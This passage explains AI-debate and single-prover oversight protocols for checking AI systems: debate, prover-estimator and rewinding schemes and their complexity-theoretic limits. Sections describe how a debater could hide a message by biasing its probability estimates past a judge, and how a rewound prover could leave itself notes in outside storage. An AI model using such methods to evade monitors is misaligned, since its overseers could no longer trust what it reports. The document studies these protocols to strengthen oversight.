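For an honest Alice to win, her argument must therefore be *stable*. In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim has the wrong answer with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument with ten necessary subclaims has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With 600 studies, someone would have to overturn about 100 of the 400 favorable ones, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies.

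If the argument is stable and an honest Alice can answer all the subclaims, she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d rounds of subclaims, whatever Bob does. If Alice always gives wrong answers, some Bob can keep her average reward as close to zero as desired, using a moderate amount of extra computation. Only the first guarantee needs stability, so an unstable argument can make Alice lose when her claim is true, but it doesn't help her win with a false one.

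The difference in rewards also has to be large enough for training to detect. With ten subclaims per round, five rounds and ρ = 4, a useful signal takes on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates to appear. If Bob disputed a random subclaim each round, it would take about 100,000. But the number of subclaims has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q = 10.

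The guarantees are also limited to average rewards over many questions, so Alice can still win a particular debate when she is wrong. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. In practice, training would have to find him some other way. The protocol is also a poor fit for mathematical proofs that need every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove such parts in Lean and using the protocol for less precise evidence.

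### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages, using versions of the language model Llama with one, three and eight billion parameters. Larger models judged the final subclaims in place of a person. The estimator learned from the errors in its probabilities, and the prover by reinforcement learning.

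Training had little effect. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the theory, but they call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish that the failures are structural, because it used small models and shallow debates, which they list as limitations, and trained the largest model for only 120 rounds. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, since the models failed to learn the game even without them. The results show that training can fail to find a good strategy that exists, but they provide little evidence about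 how well much stronger models would do.

### Honest verdicts and hidden messages

Even when the right side wins, it may have several ways to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* what else a debater can achieve by choosing among them. In their example, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but she selects her evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame, although nobody asked her to assess the cause.

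They study this in the protocol for noisy judgement. Suppose Alice wants to reveal whether a hidden statement is true. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small Δ if the statement is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. This slightly biases the recorded answers in one direction or the other.

Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the program's own chance of outputting yes. The information the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact is fully revealed. For K = 1, Δ has to be below 1/2,400. A lean that small becomes noticeable only over millions of steps, but the protocol is meant for long computations. The result on disclosure assumes that the individual answers have probabilities between 1% and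 99% and that the judge does not already know the hidden fact.

As a partial remedy, Bob may also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. This can reveal a constant lean because random errors tend to cancel out over many steps. If Δ is at least 1/(d√W), Alice's chance of winning falls to 1/150 or less, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time. However, the judge has to check more steps, and the theorem covers only this way of leaning, not other ways a debater could hide a message.

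The protocol's correctness theorem still holds, because the judge reaches the right verdict about as often as before. But the theorem's guarantee covers only the verdict, so a debater who values something besides winning can use the rest of the debate for other ends.

### Why bounded debaters fall short of PSPACE

The protocols with bounded debaters still set opponents against each other, but they cover fewer problems than the 2018 theorem does. In this table, P and NP refer to problems whose programs may consult human judgement.

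| Protocol | Honest debater | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Debate of 2018 | Unlimited | PSPACE |
| With cross-examination | Unlimited | NEXP |
| Doubly-efficient | Polynomial time | P, or its randomized version with a suitable K if judgement is noisy |
| Doubly-efficient with a witness | Polynomial time once given the witness | NP, with the same condition on K if judgement is noisy |
| Prover-estimator | Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice | Problems where both "yes" and "no" have checkable proofs, if Alice has a stable argument she can answer for |

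No protocol could extend doubly-efficient debate to PSPACE unless PSPACE is much smaller than most researchers believe. Suppose both honest strategies and the judge run in polynomial time. Then one program can play the two strategies against each other and report the judge's verdict. The verdict is correct because Alice's honest strategy beats every opponent when the answer is yes, and Bob's does when the answer is no. The program therefore solves the problem in polynomial time. If Alice needs a witness, the same program can check it, so the problem is in NP.

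Such a debate can reduce the judge's work. A computation might require a million human judgements, but the judge has to consider only one disputed step. This does not help with long quantified formulas, because nobody knows an efficient honest strategy or a short witness for them.

The same caution applies to the 2026 result that a judge needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE/poly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list the case of limited debaters as an open problem. In their 2023 paper, they asked whether there is an intermediate model in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy but does not need a complete argument that people could check. Prover-estimator debate partly answers this question, for stable arguments.

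## One prover and a judge who is a black box

Doubly-efficient debate treats human judgement as an oracle, or black box. This is a fair description of people, since we can ask a lawyer whether a clause in a contract is misleading but can't write out the calculation behind the answer. The debate theorem still holds with such a judge, but the proof of IP = PSPACE does not work. A result *relativizes* if it stays true when all the parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers.

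### Debate with an oracle

The method used in the debate about primes still works with an oracle, because only the judge's last test changes, from doing arithmetic to asking the oracle a question. Suppose the oracle is a lawyer, and Alice claims that the lawyer would object to seven of the 16 clauses in a contract, when the lawyer would object to only six. Alice splits her count between the two halves of the contract, and Bob picks a half in which her count is wrong. After four halvings they disagree about a single clause, and the judge asks the lawyer about it.

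The midpoint game for PSPACE works the same way. A program with access to an oracle has one extra kind of step, which queries the oracle and stores the answer. Alice still names midpoints and Bob still picks halves until one step is left. If that step is a query, the judge repeats it and checks that the answer matches the stored one. The backtracking program that works out the winner of a debate can also query the oracle wherever the judge would. Debate and PSPACE therefore remain equal for every oracle.

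This holds only if the program's questions have polynomial length. A memory limit doesn't guarantee that if the program can send a question to the oracle one character at a time, because it could then compose a question of 2¹⁰⁰ characters while storing only a few of them. No debater could write down such a question, and no judge could ask it. The usual definition avoids the problem by counting the question toward the program's memory limit.

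### Why the single-prover proof fails

In the run on T, the verifier finished by calculating f(5, 3) from the formula. If a person's verdict on y and z replaces the condition "y differs from z", the person can judge each of the four combinations of 0 and 1, but a question about y = 5 and z = 3 makes no sense.

With two variables, the verifier can ask all four questions and construct a polynomial that agrees with the answers. If the person says yes exactly when y and z differ, one such polynomial is y + z − 2yz. Its value at (5, 3) is −22, or 79 modulo 101. With fifty variables, the value at a single random point generally depends on all 2⁵⁰ answers. The prover can calculate this value, but the verifier has no way to check it.

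Avoiding polynomials would not help, because no single-prover protocol for PSPACE can work with every oracle. For example, the claim might be that a reviewer would approve all 2¹⁰⁰ replies an AI system might give to some request. A program with little memory can check this by asking about one reply at a time. In a debate, Bob names a reply that the reviewer would reject, and the judge asks about that one.

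A verifier facing a single prover has no such help. Suppose it asks the reviewer at most a million questions in each conversation. If the claim is true, an honest prover must convince it with probability at least 2/3. There are 2¹⁰⁰ replies, so there must be one that the verifier asks about with probability below 1 in 10²⁴. If the reviewer instead rejects only that reply, the claim is false, but a prover that sends the same messages as before still convinces the verifier with probability almost 2/3, while soundness allows at most 1/3.

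*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites Fortnow and Sipser's *Are There Interactive Protocols for co-NP Languages?* (1988) among the papers showing that efficient verification is impossible for arbitrary computations with an oracle. Fortnow and Sipser's paper came out a year before the e-mails of late 1989, so a protocol for PSPACE had to use a method that fails with some oracles. The 2026 paper cites *The Random Oracle Hypothesis Is False* (1994), by Chang and colleagues, for the fact that IP = PSPACE itself can fail with an oracle. This failure is typical, since IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability one when the oracle's answers are random.

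*Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2009) shows that IP = PSPACE still holds if the oracle comes with a low-degree extension, meaning that it also answers questions about other numbers in the field and that all its answers follow a low-degree polynomial. But a human judge has no such extension.

### The rule that results must relativize

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has a rule, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. (The team uses "interactive proof" in the broad sense that includes debate.) The argument is that the judges who matter are people, and people behave like oracles. Nobody has a circuit for a human judge, let alone a polynomial, so a guarantee that depends on having one doesn't apply.

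Under this rule, reaching PSPACE takes two competing provers instead of one. Competition can also replace algebra for NEXP. Several provers who cannot communicate can prove any NEXP claim to a polynomial-time verifier, even if they agreed beforehand to deceive it, but the proof of this result again uses algebra and fails with an oracle. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP with any oracle. In both cases, the protocol that uses competition has to assume optimal play.

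The team calls the rule only a heuristic, partly because they don't specify exactly which results count as "non-relativizing". Methods that fail with oracles are often more powerful than those that don't, so someone may still find a useful exception. The rule also applies only when the judge resembles a person. Other methods are available when a task has an exact standard of correctness. Chen and colleagues mention *self-proving models*, introduced by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, which learn to give an answer together with an interactive proof that it is correct.

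An AI judge is a different case because its workings can be inspected. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists cryptographic proofs that a large language model computed a given output. These proofs can establish what an AI judge decided, but not whether a person would have agreed.

Relativizing is also not enough to make a protocol useful. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI systems' own intuition. The 2018 debate theorem relativizes, but a debater with limited computing power can still lose to an obfuscated argument.

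### Objections to an opponent

Chen and colleagues accept that results should relativize, but want to avoid two debaters. They object that debate works only if both AI systems have the right incentives, the two are equally capable, and one is truthful. The last condition worries them most. It depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not hold for a given task.

Calling the debater "truthful" is slightly misleading. In the 2018 theorem, the debater with the right answer tells the truth only because doing so wins, and this depends on optimal play, which training cannot guarantee. If two trained debaters both prefer to mislead the judge, or if neither can find the flaw in a lie, the judge has no other safeguard, whereas a single-prover protocol would not require trusting anyone.

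Such a protocol is limited even for computations that finish in polynomial time. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that a verifier cannot check every computation that uses an oracle with much less work than running it. Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a computation whose output depends on every oracle answer being correct. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a lawyer approves all 1,000 clauses, and exactly one clause is bad. A verifier who asks about ten random clauses misses the bad one 99% of the time. In a debate, Bob points to the bad clause, and the judge asks only about that one.

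The impossibility proof uses a random oracle. According to Chiesa and colleagues, the result holds even for protocols that have many rounds and only need to withstand dishonest provers with limited computing power. Any single-prover protocol that saves work must therefore assume something about the computation or the oracle.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues' main assumption is that the computation is *ε-robust*, which means that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If an altered answer leads the program to ask different questions later, the definition takes those questions into account. Suppose a program asks 1,000 people whether a contract is fair and outputs yes if more than half of them agree. If 700 agree, someone would have to change 200 answers to alter the output. A prover who claims the output is no must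 therefore misreport at least 200 answers. A verifier who checks 20 of the 1,000 at random has about a 99% chance of catching at least one false answer.

The number of checks depends on ε, not on the total number of answers. If the program had asked a million people and 700,000 had agreed, 20 checks would work just as well.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

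Redundancy would not help with the contract that one bad clause makes unacceptable. If five lawyers rate each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still change the result. However many lawyers rate each clause, 1/ε stays above 2,000, so the verifier would have to ask more questions than there are clauses. Redundancy protects against a lawyer's mistake, but the result still depends on a single clause. Searching a long document for one serious flaw is an ordinary oversight task. For such tasks, an opponent who can point to the flaw remains much more useful than random checks.

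Even for a robust computation, checking random answers is not enough. The verifier also has to know that the prover's list of answers leads to the claimed output, and that the prover fixed the list before learning which entries the verifier would check. Chen and colleagues have two protocols that do this, only one of which uses cryptography.

The protocol without cryptography builds on *interactive proofs of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every valid one. The prover supplies those entries and the verifier checks them with the oracle. Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier must also check that the program would really have generated each question. Chen and colleagues divide the questions into d levels, where each level depends only on the answers in lower ones. The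 prover sends a checksum of every level at the start so that it can't adjust its lists later, and the verifier works back to the first level. The verifier needs about d/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors and the repetitions that make errors rarer.

The verifier needs fewer human answers this way, but its own running time can still be long. One part of it grows with εlD, where l is the number of questions in the computation and D is the depth of the circuit. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.1, this comes to ten million steps. The verifier can reduce this to 100,000 steps by treating the computation as less robust than it is, with ε = 0.001, but it then needs about 1,000 questions per level instead of ten.

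The cryptographic version needs a constant number of rounds and only about 1/ε questions, regardless of the number of levels. The prover first sends a short fingerprint of its whole list, computed with a hash function. It then proves that it knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads to the claimed output, and it reveals the entries that the verifier picks at random. The guarantee covers only provers that run in polynomial time, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find a second list with the same fingerprint.

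Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that are not robust, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the oracle for its value at G(u), and compares this with F(u). If any of the prover's answers is false, the two values being compared are given by different low-degree polynomials in u. These disagree at nearly every point, so a single question to the oracle almost always exposes the error.

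Any database has a low-degree extension, so this protocol could check an AI system's claims about a large collection of records if the database's operator were willing to compute the extension's values. For human judgement, the protocol faces the same obstacle as the proof of IP = PSPACE. Chen and colleagues see it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

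### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that controls the prover's computer can use a saved copy of the prover instead of a fingerprint. Guan and colleagues let the verifier save an AI system's state at some point in the conversation, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The restored system has no record of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first.

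Cross-examination uses the same property of AI systems, but its questions come from an opposing debater, whereas here the verifier chooses them at random. Guan and colleagues show that a prover that the verifier can rewind can prove the same things as several provers that cannot communicate.

In the protocol for robust computations, the prover first runs the computation and keeps a record of the oracle's answers and the value of every gate, encoded in an error-correcting code. The verifier asks for a few symbols of this record to check that the answers lead to the claimed output. Before each request, it resets the prover to the moment it finished the record. The verifier then picks some of the recorded answers at random, recovers them and their questions, and asks the oracle the same questions. To keep the total chance of error at 1/3 or less, it needs about 1.8/ε questions, or nine if ε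 = 0.2. Repeating the protocol lowers the error further.

The verifier has to process the circuit's description once. After that, its running time depends only on ε and the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithmic factors. The honest prover takes time proportional to the size of the computation. The protocol uses no cryptography, and its guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that isn't reset when the verifier restores the saved state. For example, an AI system that could write to a file or a website outside its own machine could leave itself notes about earlier questions.

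The protocols that save human judgements compare as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Protocol | Main assumption | Questions to the oracle | Liars it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | One debater plays the honest strategy | A constant number | Any |
| Chen and colleagues, no cryptography | Robust computation | About d/ε | Any |
| Chen and colleagues, with hash functions | Robust computation | About 1/ε | Polynomial-time only |
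| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Polynomial-time only |
| Guan and colleagues | Robust computation, prover can be rewound | About 1/ε | Any that the verifier can fully rewind |

### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Irving and colleagues had used the same images in 2018 in a small debate experiment whose judge saw only a few pixels of each image. Guan and colleagues trained a similar classifier, which identified the right digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time, and used it as the oracle. Their circuits showed the classifier many different sets of six pixels from one image and output yes if more than half of its guesses matched a proposed digit.

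They ran the protocol on 50 images and increased the number of questions in the circuit from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The chance of accepting a false claim was at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions, whatever the size of the circuit. For the largest circuits, that is 840,000 times fewer questions than running them directly would take.

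The number hardly changed because, at every size, the median circuit could tolerate changes to about 31% of the answers. A false claim therefore required at least that many wrong answers. A verifier that checks 77 answers at random misses every wrong one with probability 0.69⁷⁷, slightly less than 2⁻⁴¹.

The verifier's running time was less impressive. The verifier was slower than evaluating the circuit directly until the circuit contained about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took 12% as long as direct evaluation. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the classifier's answers were already in a table and took almost no time to look up. If each answer came from a person or a large AI model, the number of questions would matter far more than these running times.

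As a test of oversight, though, the experiment was very easy. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority the verifier doesn't need a prover, since it could estimate the result from about as many random answers. The protocol becomes useful when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and these circuits did neither. Guan and colleagues also selected images for which the smallest circuit was fairly robust. The prover was a program written to follow the protocol, so the experiment didn't test whether a trained AI system would follow it.

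A prover that predicts human judgement could also be rejected when its final claim is true, because the verifier rejects if any answer it checks differs from the oracle's. In the experiment, an honest prover always passed because it could look up the correct answers. If it had to predict a person's answers and was right 99% of the time, it would fail at least one of 77 checks about 54% of the time. Allowing a few mismatches would solve this, since a false claim needs far more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, but the verifier would have to ask more questions to keep the same protection against lies.

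### Cryptography after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Chen and colleagues' protocol with hash functions is safe only if it is infeasible to find two lists with the same fingerprint. Nobody has proved this for any hash function, and a proof would establish that P ≠ NP. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight of AI should depend on such unproven assumptions when AI systems are increasingly scrutinizing them. One of their examples is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

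*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives Monien and Speckenmeyer's 1985 algorithm as an example of earlier progress on 3-SAT. The algorithm takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for n variables, so 100 variables need roughly 10²¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every combination of values. The hypothesis allowed a smaller base like this but ruled out anything below exponential time.

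Anthropic refuted it independently of OpenAI and at about the same time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research version of its model Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The algorithm also counts how many combinations of values satisfy the formula, and Anthropic has formalized the result in Lean.

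This does not put any hash function in immediate danger. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination on formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula of that size. The hypothesis also concerned the hardest formulas of each length, while a hash function has to be hard to attack in typical cases.

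The refutation does not affect the debate theorem, IP = PSPACE or the rewinding protocol, because their proofs assume nothing about which problems are hard. It does show the risk of relying on unproven hypotheses, since many results in complexity theory depend on this one, which is now known to be false. Guan and colleagues also cite a preprint from 28 October that uses the refutation to obtain a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem whose difficulty protects many digital signatures.

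Avoiding cryptography can save time as well. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast proof system for computations without an oracle, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, partly because it didn't have to hash its long messages.

Chiesa and colleagues' protocol needs neither an opponent nor a robust computation, but it relies on cryptographic assumptions. The oracle digitally signs each of its answers. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that it has a complete set that leads to the claimed output, so the verifier never has to ask the oracle about the task itself. This works well when the oracle is a laboratory that signs its test results or a database on trusted hardware. It saves little effort when the oracle is a person, who must still answer every question the program asks and sign each answer. In debate,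 the AI systems predict those answers and a person looks at only a few.

### Moving the opponent into the verifier

Chiesa and colleagues also point out that some debates are effectively single-prover protocols. If Bob's honest strategy is an efficient program, the verifier can run that program against Alice and apply the judge's rule at the end, leaving Alice as the only prover. She can still prove true claims, because her honest strategy wins against every opponent. Her chance of getting a false claim accepted is still no more than the debate's own small chance of error, because Bob's honest strategy defeats every dishonest Alice.

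This argument requires neither a robust computation nor a special oracle, but its verifier has to do Bob's work as well as the judge's, which limits the argument's use as a way around the impossibility result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The verifier's running time is the judge's plus Bob's, up to a constant factor, and it has to make both sets of oracle queries. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge makes only a constant number of queries, while Bob reruns the disputed parts of the program. If the program calls for a million human judgements, a verifier that plays Bob's part may need about a million of them, and could just as well have run the program without Alice.

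In such a debate, the opponent, Bob, therefore contributes by doing work that the judge would otherwise have to do, including predicting what people would say. Leaving this work to Bob means relying on him to play well, and Chen and colleagues set out to remove that reliance.

Chiesa and colleagues use the same step to extend a result about privacy from single-prover protocols to debate. In their example, a company wants to prove that a secret drug molecule passes a series of laboratory tests. They show that for some computations of this kind, the prover cannot convince the judge without revealing enough to recover a valid secret. Adding an opponent who doesn't know the secret does not change this.

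The step does not work for the 2018 theorem. There Bob has unlimited computing power, and a polynomial-time verifier cannot run his strategy.

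## What goes wrong when one theorem is cited for the other

A verifier can turn some debates into single-prover protocols by playing Bob's part itself, but it can't do this with the debate in the 2018 theorem. Results about one kind of protocol rarely carry over to the other without a new argument.

| Protocol | Provers | Coins? | Algebra? | Assumption about the players | Black-box judge allowed? | Problems covered |
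|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate of 2018 | Two opponents | No | No | Both play optimally | Yes | PSPACE |
| Debate with cross-examination | Two opponents, plus copies | No | No | Both play optimally | Yes | NEXP |
| IP = PSPACE | One | Yes | Yes | None if the claim is false | No | PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two opponents | Only if judgement is noisy | No | The side with the right answer plays the honest strategy | Yes | P, or NP with a witness |
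| Prover-estimator debate | Two opponents | Yes | No | Near-optimal play and a stable argument | Yes | Problems with checkable proofs for both "yes" and "no" |
| Single prover, robust computation | One | Yes | Yes, outside the oracle | None if the claim is false, though some versions limit the prover's computing power or memory | Yes | Robust polynomial-time computations |

The two rows for PSPACE agree in the last column and in no other. Four tempting inferences ignore the columns in between.

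### "Debate reaches PSPACE, so questioning one AI system does too"

Shamir proved the conclusion for the case where the verifier has the whole formula written out. But it doesn't follow from the debate theorem, whose proof only gives the judge a way to compare moves that two opponents have chosen. If Bob leaves and the judge picks y in F by tossing a coin, Alice gets a false claim accepted half the time. In the version of F with 50-bit strings, she almost always succeeds.

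When the judge is a person, the premise is true but the conclusion is false. Two debaters can settle whether a reviewer would approve all 2¹⁰⁰ possible replies to a request, but a verifier with only one AI system can't check that system's answer using any feasible number of questions to the reviewer.

Interviewing an AI system is also very different from running Shamir's protocol. In the interview format, called *consultancy*, one system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) summarizes two experiments from 2024 that compared consultancy with debate. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, although debate had only a limited advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the systems to persuade the judge made the judge more accurate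 in debates but not in consultancy. These experiments suggest that the opponent matters in practice as well, but they don't test a theorem, since a judge who asks questions in English has no polynomials to check.

### "Interactive proofs are sound against any prover, so debate is too"

This mistake is easy to make because both formal definitions contain the word "any". In the definition of interactive proofs that Hammond and Adam-Day use, the verifier must reject a false claim with high probability when it talks to any prover. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of debate, "any" applies to only one of the two debaters, because the honest prover must be able to force the right outcome against any strategy of the dishonest one.

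In a debate over F, Alice sets z = 0 and Bob carelessly answers y = 1. The judge sees two different values and accepts F, which is false, even though everyone followed the rules. In an interactive proof, by contrast, a careless prover can only make the verifier reject.

Small error rates add up in longer debates. Suppose the midpoint game lasts 100 rounds, a lying Alice always keeps exactly one half false, and Bob has a 1% chance of picking the wrong half in each round. A single mistake lets Alice win, because the half Bob picks is true and she can defend it honestly for the rest of the debate. The probability that Bob makes no mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Alice's false claim wins about 63% of the time.

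Repeating an interactive proof and taking the majority result makes it more reliable, but doing the same for debates with this Bob makes them less reliable. If his slips are independent, the majority verdict of 101 debates is wrong more than 99% of the time. To keep Alice's chance of winning a single debate down to 1%, Bob can slip in only about one round in 10,000.

A flawed judge can also let a liar win against a strong opponent. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues chose both players' moves with a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations per move. The liar had to name a false digit, and the players then revealed six pixels to the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

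The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* guarantees that honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it works for each debater whatever the other does. This sounds like soundness against any prover. Suppose a statistical method counts as justified if a simple majority of the published papers on it support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If there is no majority, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts in favor, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she misreported. The debate then continues about that paper. With five such steps, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false final claim, so enough repetitions will expose her.

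If Alice's argument depends on nearly every paper, as when 50 out of 99 are in favor, Bob can win by showing that it is too sensitive to errors. An honest Alice must therefore choose arguments that still hold when there are a few mistakes.

This strategy works whatever Alice does, but only if Bob follows it. If he always picks the best-known paper, and that paper does support the method, Alice's false claim survives. A dominant strategy gives a debater a good reason to play honestly, but the judge still depends on the debater doing so.

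### "IP = PSPACE fails with oracles, so the debate theorem does too"

If a sommelier's opinion replaces the condition in T, the claim becomes "for every dish y on the menu there is a wine z that goes with it". Bob names a dish, Alice names a wine, and the judge asks the sommelier about that one pair. The debate still works because the judge only has to ask about dishes on the menu, but Shamir's proof breaks down because its verifier has to ask about dishes that are not on it.

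Nayebi (2025) comes close to making this inference in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. In the introduction to the paper's first version, Nayebi writes that IP = PSPACE does not hold in debate's setup, where human judgement is an oracle, and that later work (doubly-efficient debate) avoids this problem by requiring the AI prover to be efficient as well.

Nayebi is right that IP = PSPACE can fail with an oracle. But the 2018 theorem doesn't use IP = PSPACE, so debate never had this problem. Limiting the prover's computing power wouldn't have solved it either, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's impossibility result covers single-prover protocols that only have to withstand provers with limited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate works with an oracle because it keeps the opposing debater. It limits the honest debater's running time because no real system can run an exponential-time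 strategy.

A footnote in the same introduction gives a much better precedent for debate. In it, Nayebi compares the way debaters narrow down a disagreement with the recursive splitting in the proof of Savitch's theorem, which implies that guessing adds no power to a computer with polynomial memory. That proof uses the same midpoints as the debate about a long computation.

Nayebi also writes that the number of messages can be exponential in the 2018 version of debate. In the theorem, the debaters make only polynomially many statements, though a debater may need exponential time to work out what to say. These slips concern earlier work and don't affect Nayebi's own theorems, which are about how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they approximately agree.

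### "The classes are equal, so the guarantees are interchangeable"

If two kinds of protocol cover the same class, every question in that class has a suitable judge in one and a suitable verifier in the other, but a finished conversation can still prove much less under one protocol than under the other.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) ranks methods for training AI systems by the problems they can solve. A commenter on the post compared debate with interactive proofs, using Aaronson's example of an alien who could prove to us which side has a winning strategy in chess. The commenter first thought interactive proofs were more powerful than debate, but then noted that both reach PSPACE. The commenter concluded that a guarantee of winning whenever a winning strategy exists is almost as good as a proof that one exists.

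The comment distinguishes the two protocols and is right about the class. But if the aliens instead offered us a debate, in which two of them played a game of chess and White won, we could conclude that White had a winning strategy only if we already knew that both had played perfectly. The single alien's proof would convince us even if we thought the alien was a liar.

Hubinger's definition rules out the mistake. A training method "accesses" a class if a person with polynomial time can set up the training so that an optimal model answers every question in that class correctly. Hubinger adds that this doesn't mean the person could verify the answers. He does misreport Irving and colleagues as noting that debate reaches only NP without optimal play. In their 2018 paper, they say this about direct judging, which has no opponent.

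In another comment under Hubinger's post, a reader objects to all such results, arguing that physical machines can't solve problems outside P but optimal debaters could. So nobody can build optimal debaters, and a safety argument about them doesn't apply to the systems we can build. This objection assumes that PSPACE is larger than P. Someone replied that it can still be useful to know how a method behaves at its optimum.

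The limits of physical machines are a good objection to debate because they remove the assurance behind a debate's verdict, but they affect an interactive proof much less. A prover too weak to calculate Shamir's polynomials will fail to prove true claims, but it still has almost no chance of getting a false one accepted.

Procedures that correspond to the same complexity class can also differ greatly in length. Irving and colleagues expected debate and amplification to have similar capabilities because both correspond to PSPACE, but they gave an example where the two differ. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best of a million in two statements. Alice names a place, and Bob names a better one if there is one. Amplification has to combine comparisons in a tree about 20 levels deep.

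Even the match between the classes depends on the details of the model. If amplification's recursion is limited to polynomial depth, it reaches only PSPACE. In July 2020, a follow-up to Hubinger's post showed that it reaches EXP without that limit, because the question of what a computer's memory cell contains after exponentially many steps can be reduced to a few short questions about the step before.

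People who confuse the two guarantees check the wrong things. Better random numbers don't help a debate in which the opposing debater misses the flaw. An interactive proof needs random numbers that the prover can't predict, but training the prover to be honest doesn't strengthen the proof's protection against false claims.

### How authors state the claim

Most of these texts keep the two theorems separate. The abstract of the 2018 paper states the claim with both of its conditions, optimal play and a polynomial-time judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea behind debate to the alternating machines of 1981 and treats single-prover proofs as a separate line of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do the same in their paper on prover-estimator debate.

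Chen and colleagues state outright that the debate theorem relativizes and IP = PSPACE does not. Their account of the history is less accurate. They write that researchers studied debate because they were looking for results that relativize, but Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

Authors tend to drop the conditions when they shorten the claim. Hammond and Adam-Day have a table of protocols that lists debate with two provers and their own protocol with one. The table gives PSPACE as the complexity of both and has no column for assumptions about the players. Hammond and Adam-Day don't confuse the two protocols, but someone who looked only at the table would think they differ just in the number of provers.

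Calling Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocol "PSPACE" is also an idealization. Shamir's verifier follows fixed rules, while theirs is a neural network that learns from labelled examples what to ask and when to accept, so its soundness depends on what it has learned. For a simpler game with one message from the prover, they show that training both networks to an equilibrium can fail to produce a valid proof system, even when one exists.

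Brown-Cohen and colleagues call debate a "deterministic interactive proof model" with two competing provers. This is correct if "interactive proof" can include more than one prover. In the narrow sense, which allows only one, a deterministic interactive proof reaches only NP, so a reader who missed the words "two competing" would place debate in NP instead of PSPACE.

### What the connection is good for

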